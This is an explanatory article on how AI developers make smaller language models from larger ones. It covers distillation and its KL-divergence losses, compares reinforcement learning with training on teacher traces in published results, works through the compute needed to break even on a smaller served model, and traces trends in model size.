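# Scaling Down Frontier Models with Generated Data, Training Environments and Rewards

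## What it means to scale a model down after it has learned

Downscaling means producing a smaller AI model that keeps a capability first reached by a larger one. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, usually train a very large model first and find that it can do something earlier models could not, such as fixing a bug in an unfamiliar codebase. They then use it to train a smaller model, which they serve to most customers because it costs less to run and answers faster. The models of that generation help to build the next large model, which is scaled down in turn.

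Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, explained the reasoning in *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a February 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast. The frontier model, the most capable one a company has, is where developers see what has become possible, but it is too slow and expensive for many uses. Dean thinks a company cannot build only the affordable model, because that model gets much of its ability from the large one. He added that for several generations, Google's small Flash model has matched or beaten the previous generation's larger Pro model.

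### Parameters, tokens and probabilities

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

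Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and after "The boat crossed the" the model assigns logits of 4.09 to "river", 3.66 to "lake" and 0 to "spoon". Their exponentials are about 60, 39 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The software draws one token with those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

In the simplest design, every parameter takes part in computing every token. Many large models instead use a mixture of experts, in which a small routing component sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the operator needs, while the number of active parameters, those used for any single token, determines most of the computation. The Latent Space notes on Dean's work mention models with trillions of parameters, of which 1 to 5 percent are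 active. At 3 percent, a model with a trillion parameters uses 30 billion for each token. "Smaller" can therefore refer to either number, and a developer can reduce one without changing the other.

### How a model learns

Training starts with pre-training, in which the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. The penalty at each position, called the cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. After "The boat crossed the", a model might give "river" a probability of 0.60 and "spoon" a probability of 0.01. The loss is then −ln 0.60, or 0.51, if the next token is "river", and −ln 0.01, or 4.61, if it is "spoon". The result of pre-training is a base model, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel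 in October 2025 as autocomplete.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same training calculation on a much smaller set of example conversations. The model quickly starts to respond like an assistant and retains what it learned earlier.

Reinforcement learning does not need example answers. The model produces rollouts, each a complete attempt at a task, and a program or another model gives each rollout a reward, usually a single number. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring rollouts less probable. This allows a model to find solutions that no human wrote down, but it provides little information per rollout. A rollout may be many thousands of tokens long and receive only one number at the end, which Karpathy has compared to sucking supervision through a straw. A larger model can provide far more information because it gives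 a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position in the text, which is 100,000 probabilities per position for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

### Two ways to measure the gap

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. When those outputs are probabilities, the developer needs a measure of how far the student's differ from the teacher's. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which comes in two directions. Write *p* for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, and add up over all tokens *j*:

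Forward KL = Σ p(j) × ln( p(j) / q(j) )

Reverse KL = Σ q(j) × ln( q(j) / p(j) )

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, while reverse KL uses the student's. Comparing two imperfect students of the teacher above, which puts 0.60 on "river", 0.39 on "lake" and 0.01 on "spoon", shows the difference.

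| Student's probabilities (river, lake, spoon) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out: 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.24 + 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.31 | −0.16 − 0.08 + 1.02 = 0.78 |
| Concentrated: 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | −0.29 + 1.16 + 0 = 0.87 | 0.47 − 0.06 + 0 = 0.41 |

The spread-out student has the lower forward KL. The concentrated student assigns almost no probability to "lake", a token to which the teacher assigns 39 percent, and that alone adds 1.16 to its forward KL. Under reverse KL, the concentrated student scores lower. The spread-out student puts 30 percent on "spoon", where the teacher puts 1 percent, which adds 1.02 to its reverse KL. The concentrated student's low probability on "lake" adds almost nothing, because tokens that a student rarely produces count for little in the average. A student that cannot copy the teacher exactly will therefore tend to cover all of the teacher's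 options under forward KL and to concentrate on one good option under reverse KL.

A student that can copy the teacher does not have to make this choice. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that both directions produce nearly the same training updates when the student is already close to the teacher. The direction matters when the two differ, as they often do when one is much smaller. For forward KL, the paper proves that once training has settled at an optimum, the student's average entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, exactly equals the teacher's average entropy plus the remaining KL divergence, so any remaining mismatch makes the student more uncertain than the teacher. Reverse KL has no such guarantee. It usually lowers entropy, but in the paper's toy model it raised entropy once the student had too many contexts to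 fit.

Experiments on language models show this narrowing. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, used reverse KL to distil an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 1.7-billion-parameter one, then had both answer competition mathematics problems. High-entropy positions made up 18.5 percent of the tokens in the teacher's answers but only 6.8 percent in the student's. In mathematics, several next steps would often work at such positions, so the student had lost valid alternatives along with noise.

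This does not make forward KL the better choice everywhere. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) recommends it after distilling a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher into a 546-million-parameter student, which reached a lower cross-entropy with forward KL (2.42) than with reverse KL (2.70). But cross-entropy is close to what forward KL minimises, so the test favours forward KL, and it does not measure which student would write better answers. Zucchet and Linderman point out that ordinary pre-training is also a case of forward KL. The teacher is the unknown distribution behind the training text, and the developer has only samples from it.

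### From model compression to distillation

The idea is older than language models. *Model Compression* (Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) presents a method for replacing an ensemble, a group of models that vote or average their predictions, with one small neural network. As *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) describes it, the method runs unlabelled data through the ensemble, records its scores, and trains the small network to reproduce them. The small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters and were often just as accurate.

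Ba and Caruana then used the method to test what a small network can learn. On a standard speech dataset, a network with one hidden layer and about 12 million parameters got 23.1 percent of phonemes wrong when they trained it on the human labels. When they trained a similar network on the averaged logits of nine larger models, the error fell to 21.6 percent, slightly better than a three-layer network of the same size trained on the labels. So the small network could represent the better solution, but training on the labels had failed to find it. They concluded that the complexity of what a model has learned and the size best suited to learning it are different things. In this sense, a model is over-parameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to represent what it has learned. No student matched the nine-model ensemble's error of 18.5 percent. Ba and Caruana attributed the need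 for a teacher to the learning algorithms of the time, so better algorithms might not need one.

The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They compared the teacher to an insect larva, built for extracting energy from its surroundings, and the student to the adult, built for travel and reproduction. Their central observation was that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is many times less likely to mistake one for a carrot, and the label "BMW" leaves this out. Because these probabilities can be too small to affect training, they divided the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 2, "spoon" in the earlier example rises from 0.01 to about 0.07.

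On images of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained without any safeguard against overfitting made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74. They also removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test after they corrected a single number that had made it answer "3" too rarely. They tuned that correction on the test set itself.

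Google's researchers now describe the origin of this work differently from the 2015 paper. Dean recalled on the podcast a dataset of 300 million images and perhaps 50 specialist models, each good at one group of categories such as mammals, which were too costly to serve together. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, an edited transcript from mid-2026, gives the same figures and adds that the team distilled the 50 into a single model. The 2015 paper reports 61 specialists and 100 million images, and Hinton and colleagues wrote that they had not yet shown they could distil the specialists back into one network. They did distil an ensemble of ten speech models into one. A single model from the ensemble classified 58.9 percent of audio frames correctly, the ten together 61.1 percent, and the distilled model 60.8 percent. The paper is the more reliable source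 for what they had done by then. In The Transcript Desk's version, the speakers describe current practice as one excellent teacher, one student and a recipe close to the original.

### Karpathy's argument that models must grow before they shrink

In July 2024, when OpenAI released a cheap model called GPT-4o mini, Karpathy offered a different reason for building the large model first. In pre-training, a model learns to continue arbitrary passages from the internet, which is a closed-book memory test. Models do this well enough to recite obscure facts and strings of random-looking characters, but they need many parameters to do so. The same text contains examples of good reasoning, but they are so mixed with facts that a model cannot easily learn the reasoning without storing the facts too. A sufficiently capable model could rewrite the text to make the reasoning stand out. A smaller model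 could then learn from the rewritten version, and each generation would prepare better data for the next. Karpathy called this a "staircase of improvement" and expected that it would eventually make even a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, seem smart to most people, though it might have to look up some facts.

In the interview with Patel fifteen months later, Karpathy still held most of these views and guessed that a billion parameters might be enough for what he called a cognitive core. He said that a random document from a pre-training set is usually garbage, and that large models use most of their capacity to compress such documents. He also emphasized distillation more than before. He said a future small model would probably learn from a much better model as well as from cleaner data, and that almost any good small model today is "almost certainly distilled".

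These are an experienced practitioner's judgements, and Karpathy did not claim to have tested them. The argument works only if memorised facts take up most of a large model's parameters, and if the rewriting needs a model larger than the one that will learn from it. Karpathy also raised a difficulty with the plan. A model asked ten times for its thoughts on the same book chapter gives nearly the same answer each time, and a student trained on too much of such text gets worse.

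### Other ways to make a model cheaper

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, but it still has the same number of parameters, stored less precisely. Pruning reduces the number of parameters by deleting weights or whole layers, and developers often use distillation afterwards to recover lost performance.

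Downscaling is harder to separate from simply training a small model for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, developers between 2020 and March 2023 chose the model size that would reach a given capability with the least training computation, and under that rule a bigger budget calls for a bigger model. Once serving users makes up a large part of the cost, developers can save money by training a smaller model on more tokens than the rule recommends. Meta did this with Llama 3 70B, which used more training computation than Llama 2 70B at the same size. This approach needs no teacher model. Karpathy told Patel that models had also shrunk because companies had moved part of their budgets from pre-training to reinforcement learning and other later stages. So when a new small model beats an old large one, the comparison alone cannot show that a larger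 model was used to make it.

### What a large model can supply

A larger model can help a smaller one by supplying probabilities, text, environments or grades.

Probabilities give the student the most detail, because it receives the full distribution, such as 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, at each position. The student's developer needs the teacher's logits, or at least the highest ones, and the method is much easier to use if both models divide text into the same tokens.

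Text is easier to pass on. The teacher writes explanations, worked solutions or records of its actions, and the student trains on them as it would on human writing. The text shows only the token the teacher chose at each position, so a student that reads "river" learns nothing directly about the 0.39 probability the teacher gave "lake". But the developer can check the text, remove the bad parts and use it to train a student of any design.

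An environment is a task with a starting state, a set of tools and a way to score the result. For example, a large model might create one by adding a bug to a working program and writing tests that a correct fix must pass. The student then makes its own attempts at a fix and doesn't need to see the large model's solution.

The large model can also grade the student's own attempts. It may compare an answer with a reference solution, score it against a list of criteria, or compute the probability of each token in it. The last method uses the teacher's probabilities again, this time on text the student wrote.

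## Why the large model comes first

The main argument for training a large model before a small one is that learning a capability takes more parameters than storing it. Ba and Caruana's speech networks fit that pattern, since a small network could represent a better solution than it found from the labels. For the argument to apply to today's language models, a small model must be able to store a capability it has been taught, and it must do worse when it has to find that capability alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the bottleneck as "exploration, not representation", but the evidence for the second condition is weaker than that phrase suggests.

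### Large models learn faster and compress well

In *Train Large, Then Compress*, Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) trained many sizes of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on about 3.4 billion words from Wikipedia and online books. The larger versions needed fewer updates to reach a given error. Each update took longer, but the larger models still reached that error in less time. For a fixed training time, the best choice was to train a very large model and stop long before it had finished improving.

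A large model is expensive to run, so "Train Large, Then Compress" tested how much accuracy models of different sizes lose when compressed. Each model was trained for a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, and then fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The large models lost less accuracy than the small ones when their weights were stored in 4 bits. Models were also pruned by setting the smallest 15 percent of their weights to zero, training them briefly to recover, and repeating both steps until as many as 90 percent of the weights were gone. At almost every memory budget, a heavily compressed large model was more accurate than a lightly compressed small one.

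The large models seem to have compressed more easily because of their size. They had also stopped training further from their best performance, which might have made them easier to compress. But when Li and colleagues compressed copies of the same model saved at different points in its training, the loss of accuracy was about the same each time.

These results fit the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019. Training starts from random weights, and some small part of the network may by luck start with weights well suited to learning the task. A larger network contains more small parts, so it is more likely to have a lucky one. Li and colleagues also report that the larger their models were, the smaller the part needed to reach a given accuracy. They did not test whether lucky starting weights were the reason.

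The experiment supports the argument for downscaling only indirectly. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the larger models' advantage depended on plentiful data. With 5 percent of the text, the largest models no longer trained faster, and with 1 percent they overfitted and ended up worse than smaller ones. Pruning also keeps weights that the large model has already learned, whereas a student in distillation must train its own. Li and colleagues left distillation out because it can take a lot of computation or reduce accuracy.

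### Reinforcement learning needs some successes

Reinforcement learning gives a second reason to start large. It strengthens what a model already does at least occasionally, so the model needs a reasonable chance of answering correctly at the start, as *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) points out. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a base model with 671 billion parameters that solved 15.6 percent of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) early in training. Reinforcement learning alone raised that to 77.9 percent and produced a model called R1-Zero.

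DeepSeek had first tried a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves and could not use the extra length to reason better. Only the models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters showed clear gains.

Size was not the whole explanation, because another 7-billion-parameter model in the same paper did improve. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates. The trained model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. DeepSeek chose this model because Alibaba had released it a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its training data could not have contained a reasoning model's traces. A small model with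 suitable pre-training could therefore make progress on its own, though this one still scored far below R1-Zero.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured the effect of size more systematically. They used reinforcement learning to train 63 models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Write *L* for the share of test problems that a model gets wrong, *C* for the computation spent and *N* for the number of parameters. Their results followed a straight line on logarithmic axes:

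log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

The slope *k* measures how efficiently a model learns. If *k* were 0.1, ten times as much computation would multiply the error by 10 to the power of −0.1, or about 0.79. The slope depended on size as follows:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

Here K_max is the highest possible slope, and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of it. A model three times as large as N₀ reaches three quarters, and further growth adds less and less. In the experiments, larger models started with fewer errors and usually improved faster, but the benefit shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. When computation was limited, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion one because each update took less computation, so it could make more of them. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, found the same trade-off between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters,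 in a small study with few repeated runs.

### The direct test in the R1 paper

DeepSeek also trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. The other received only supervised fine-tuning, on 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had generated with R1, the finished reasoning model that followed R1-Zero. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt. MATH-500 contains mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

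| Test | 32B after its own reinforcement learning | 32B fine-tuned on R1's traces | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The two copies had the same number of parameters, so capacity cannot explain the difference between them. The network could represent a better solution than its own reinforcement learning found. Training on the traces closed 78 percent of the gap between the self-trained copy and R1 on AIME, but only 43 percent on GPQA. The self-trained copy still trailed when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each AIME problem, scoring 60.0 percent to the distilled copy's 83.3 percent.

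DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning on smaller models takes enormous computation and may still perform worse than distillation. It added that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. These results date from January 2025, when few outsiders knew how to train a reasoning model, and they come from one company's training recipe. A better recipe might have improved the small model trained with reinforcement learning.

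### Repetitions and exceptions

Several developers soon reported the same pattern. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, reports that reinforcement learning did worse than distillation on the smaller models in preliminary experiments. Nvidia therefore used reinforcement learning for reasoning only on its largest model, with the aim of surpassing the teacher model. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) repeats the comparison on a model with 950 million parameters. The base model scored 57.0 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after reinforcement learning and 74.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning. But the reinforcement learning lasted only 100 steps, or 25,600 rollouts, so it was a much weaker attempt than DeepSeek's.

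Mistral reported a different result in *Magistral* (2025). It trained a 24-billion-parameter model in three ways: with reinforcement learning alone, with training on traces from its larger Magistral Medium, and with training on those traces followed by reinforcement learning.

| Test, single attempt | Reinforcement learning only | Traces only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 70.7 |
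| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 62.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 46.4 | 52.2 | 55.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.4 | 93.2 | 95.9 |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 63.4 | 68.2 |

Reinforcement learning alone roughly matched distillation, doing better in science and worse in programming. Mistral presented this as contradicting DeepSeek's finding.

*Scale or Reason?* (2025) nevertheless counts Mistral's result as support for distillation, citing averages of 60.71 for the distilled model and 58.91 for the self-trained one. Those averages include each year's AIME twice, once for single attempts and once for majority votes among 64 answers. With single attempts only, the distilled model averages 54.2 on Mistral's seven tests and the self-trained one 53.8, nearly a tie. For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter models, the corresponding averages are 71.55 and 58.45. The size of the advantage depends on who runs the reinforcement learning,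 and perhaps on the teacher, since Magistral Medium scored lower than R1 on AIME.

In March 2025 Alibaba released QwQ-32B, built on the same Qwen2.5-32B that DeepSeek had used. Crystal Liu, writing for Alibaba's news site, credited reinforcement learning for its performance. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Compact Reasoning*, it scored 79.5 percent on AIME 2024, almost level with R1's 79.8 and far above the 47.0 that DeepSeek had reached. But Weights & Biases' *QwQ 32B R1 Performance with 20x less parameters* reports that the reinforcement learning began from a version already trained on long worked examples of reasoning. Alibaba did not disclose its training data, so QwQ-32B does not show what a model can do without a teacher.

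The two methods also work well in sequence, since a small model can start by learning from a teacher and then learn more from its own attempts. Nvidia's *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) started from R1's distilled students with 7 and 14 billion parameters and improved both with reinforcement learning. At 7 billion parameters, a rival model trained only by distillation was still better at mathematics. At 14 billion and above, the paper suggests that reinforcement learning has more potential. In Mistral's test, the combination also gave the best result on most benchmarks.

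### How much a small model can hold

R1's smaller students performed worse. On AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 percent, the 14-billion one 69.7, the 7-billion one 55.5 and the 1.5-billion one 28.9. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) takes this decline as a sign that capabilities are much harder to distil into smaller students. Its author would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of capabilities.

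Models with 1.5 billion parameters can score far higher than 28.9 percent in competition mathematics, however. In November 2025 the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo presented VibeThinker-1.5B in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025). The model beat R1 on AIME 2025 after training that cost less than $8,000. That sum cannot include everything the model depended on, because a model of this kind starts from an already pre-trained base.

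Its successor, *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), goes further and compares a model with 3 billion parameters to some of the largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

| Model | Total parameters | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 86.0 |
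| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 87.6 |

The small model also did well on new programming problems. It passed 123 of 128 submissions to LeetCode contests held between late April and the end of May 2026, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Xu and colleagues explain the table with a hypothesis that resembles Karpathy's cognitive core. They propose that reasoning towards a checkable answer consists of a limited set of skills, such as searching, respecting constraints and correcting errors, which a network can store compactly because it reuses them, while knowledge of the world requires room for many separate facts. That would explain why the 3-billion-parameter model keeps up in mathematics but trails by 12 to 17 points on GPQA.

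The same paper also reports a result that complicates this explanation: Qwen3.5-4B, with only a billion more parameters than VibeThinker, scored 76.2 on GPQA but 84.0 on AIME 2026. Part of VibeThinker's weakness in science may therefore come from training that concentrated on mathematics and code. In addition, GPQA tests reasoning as well as knowledge.

VibeThinker-3B is good evidence that a small model can have a demanding capability, but it learned that capability with help from other models. Before any reinforcement learning, it was trained on several solutions to each problem, generated by what Xu and colleagues call strong teacher models. Programs and other models had already removed the wrong solutions. The paper does not report a version trained without the teachers' solutions.

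### When a smaller model pays for itself

Even a large model that is easy to train may be too expensive to serve. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger model, V4-Pro, that uses 49 billion active parameters per token, and a smaller one, V4-Flash, that uses 13 billion. DeepSeek trained Pro on 33 trillion tokens and Flash on 32 trillion.

Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because calculating how to change the weights takes about four more.

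- Training Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion = 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations
- Serving one token with Pro: 2 × 49 billion = 98 billion operations
- Serving one token with Flash: 2 × 13 billion = 26 billion operations
- Saving per token: 98 billion − 26 billion = 72 billion operations

Dividing the training cost by the saving per token gives a break-even point of about 35 trillion tokens. A service that handled 100 billion tokens a day would reach it in just under a year.

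The same calculation works for any pair of models. If *s* is the smaller model's active parameters as a share of the larger one's, and *D* is the number of tokens in the smaller model's training, then:

Tokens to break even = 3 × D × s / (1 − s)

To break even, a model half the size of the larger one must serve three times as many tokens as it trained on. A model a quarter of the size must serve as many tokens as it trained on, and a model a tenth of the size only a third as many. Flash is slightly more than a quarter the size of Pro, so it breaks even after serving slightly more than its 32 trillion training tokens.

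The calculation leaves out some of the computation needed to make the small model, including the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts this at 100,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero, or 3.75 percent of its pre-training computation, but adds that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning computation more than tenfold between o1 and o3. If later training used half as much computation as pre-training, Flash would break even at 52 trillion tokens. If DeepSeek had run Pro, the teacher, over all 32 trillion training tokens to record its probabilities, that would have taken 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations, more than training Flash, and raised the break-even point to about 78 trillion tokens. The calculation also omits experiments and failed runs, and Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their computation for experiments.

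The saving per token is also only approximate, because the calculation leaves out the work of looking back over earlier text. For a text of a million tokens, DeepSeek reports that Pro uses 27 percent of V3.2's computation per token and Flash uses 10 percent. Flash therefore uses 37 percent as much computation as Pro, compared with 27 percent by active parameters alone. But Flash needs far less memory, with 284 billion parameters in total to Pro's 1.6 trillion, so it fits on far fewer chips. Flash also needs a larger thinking budget to match Pro on reasoning tasks, and if it had to write 3.8 times as many tokens for the same result, it would save no computation.

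None of this shows that a company should build the large model in the first place, because the break-even point assumes that Pro exists anyway. If DeepSeek had wanted Pro only as a teacher, it would have had to count Pro's training, about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, as part of the compute needed for Flash. That is nearly four times the compute Flash itself took, and it would be worthwhile only if no method using less compute could make Flash as good.

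### How model sizes have moved

From 2018 to early 2023, the best-known models grew quickly. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. For GPT-4, the research group Epoch AI uses an estimate of 1.8 trillion. Then the trend reversed. In December 2024, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

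Neither company had published these figures, so Epoch AI estimated them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Epoch AI modelled the speed and cost of running different-sized versions of GPT-4 on rented chips, and GPT-4o's speed and price fit a model about an eighth as large as GPT-4. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

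Besides longer training and distillation, Epoch AI gave three reasons for the change. Newer scaling research had shown that a given training budget was better spent on a smaller model and more text. Reasoning models write many tokens that the user never sees, which makes fast generation more valuable. And companies had begun using computation to produce better training text rather than to train bigger models.

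Epoch AI expected models to stop shrinking. It gave an 80 percent probability that most models of the next generation, which it expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. It also gave a probability of about 60 percent that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years. The first forecast is hard to check because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still do not disclose the sizes of their models. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, the parameter column is blank for every proprietary model.

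Open-weight models did get larger. In December 2024, the best two by Epoch AI's account were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. By 2026, GLM-5 had 744 billion, Kimi K2.5 had a trillion and V4-Pro had 1.6 trillion, close to the estimate for GPT-4. V4-Pro is more than ten times the size of either 2024 model, but it needs less computation per token because it uses only 49 billion parameters for each token, while the earlier models used all of theirs.

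Another way to measure the trend is by the number of parameters needed to reach a given score. In December 2024, Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University defined a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. They found that the highest density among open models had doubled about every three months, a trend they called the densing law.

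Single tests can suggest much faster progress. VibeThinker-1.5B beat R1 on AIME 2025 ten months after R1's release in January 2025. It had less than a four-hundredth of R1's total parameters, or a twenty-fifth of its active ones. At the densing law's pace, parameter counts would fall about tenfold in that time. On GPQA, R1 scored 71.5, and by June 2026 Qwen3.5-4B had passed it with 4 billion parameters. These ratios apply to particular tests, which developers can deliberately train for, and don't measure the models' general ability. The densing law averages over several tests, so it is less affected by such training, but it does not explain why density rises. Distillation, cleaner text, longer training and better designs all contribute.

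### Progress without a larger teacher

DeepSeek's models show how much a small model can gain from better design and training. In DeepSeek's internal tests, V4-Flash-Base, with 284 billion parameters (13 billion active), scored higher than V3.2-Base, with 671 billion (37 billion active), on 17 of 24 benchmarks. Both are base models, tested before any fine-tuning or distillation from specialists.

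| Benchmark | V3.2-Base | V4-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Parametric (factual recall) | 27.1 | 33.9 |
| Simple-QA Verified (factual recall) | 28.3 | 30.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 62.8 | 69.5 |
| LongBench-V2 (long texts) | 40.2 | 44.7 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 60.5 | 57.4 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 |

*DeepSeek-V4* credits architecture, better data and improved training, and does not mention distillation. The result counts somewhat against the idea that small models improve mainly because large ones teach them. It also suggests that factual knowledge does not depend only on size, since the smaller model recalled more facts. A larger model may still have helped produce the "better data", because developers can use one to select or rewrite training text.

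Epoch AI estimates that, without distillation, a developer would need several times as much pre-training computation to match the GPQA scores of R1's students, and hundreds of times as much or more to match their MATH scores. The effect looks smaller over a wider range of tests. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though other improvements also contributed. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computation needed for broad capabilities several-fold. Better training methods can also bring large savings without a larger teacher model. Flash-Base outperformed V3.2-Base on most tests with 2.4 times fewer total parameters and 2.8 times fewer active ones.

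## Training the smaller model on the larger model's token probabilities

Google, Meta and Mistral have pre-trained small models on a larger model's token probabilities, a method known as logit distillation. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) states that Gemini 2.5 models of Flash size and smaller use this method and that it improves them significantly. *Distilled Pretraining* (Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja, 2025) lists Meta's Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick as further examples.

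### One training step

Logit distillation uses the same documents as ordinary pre-training. For each passage, the software does the following:

1. It runs the passage through the teacher, whose weights stay fixed. A single pass produces its probabilities for every position, based only on the tokens before that position.
2. It runs the same passage through the student, which produces its own probabilities at the same positions.
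3. It computes the forward KL between the two at each position and averages the results.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to reduce that average.

Neither model writes any text. In on-policy distillation, by contrast, the student writes the text and the loss is usually reverse KL.

Part of the forward KL depends only on the teacher's probabilities. Training the student cannot change that part, so developers leave it out and minimise the rest:

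Distillation loss = −τ² × Σ p(j) × ln q(j)

Here *p* and *q* are the teacher's and student's probabilities after dividing the logits by the temperature τ, and the sum runs over all tokens *j*. The factor τ² makes up for the smaller updates that a high temperature causes. When τ is 1, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with the teacher's probabilities as the target instead of the actual next token. *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on a family of Google's open-weight models, gives this version of the loss.

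Many developers mix the distillation loss with the ordinary one:

Total loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × distillation loss

When λ is 0, the student learns only from the text. When λ is 1, it learns only from the teacher's probabilities.

### What the probabilities add

Goyal and colleagues give the example of the prompt "I go to", which could continue with "office", "gym" or "restaurant" but hardly with "3". Suppose these four tokens are the whole vocabulary, the student starts by giving each a probability of 0.25, and the next word in the training text is "gym". Training changes each of the student's logits in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for "gym" and 0 for the other three tokens. The teacher's probabilities below are invented for illustration.

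| Token | Teacher's probability | Change from the text alone | Change from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| office | 0.40 | −0.25 | +0.15 |
| gym | 0.35 | +0.75 | +0.10 |
| restaurant | 0.24 | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

Training on the text alone lowers the smaller model's probabilities for "office" and "restaurant" as much as its probability for "3". Training on the larger model's probabilities raises those for "office" and "gym", leaves the one for "restaurant" almost unchanged and lowers the one for "3".

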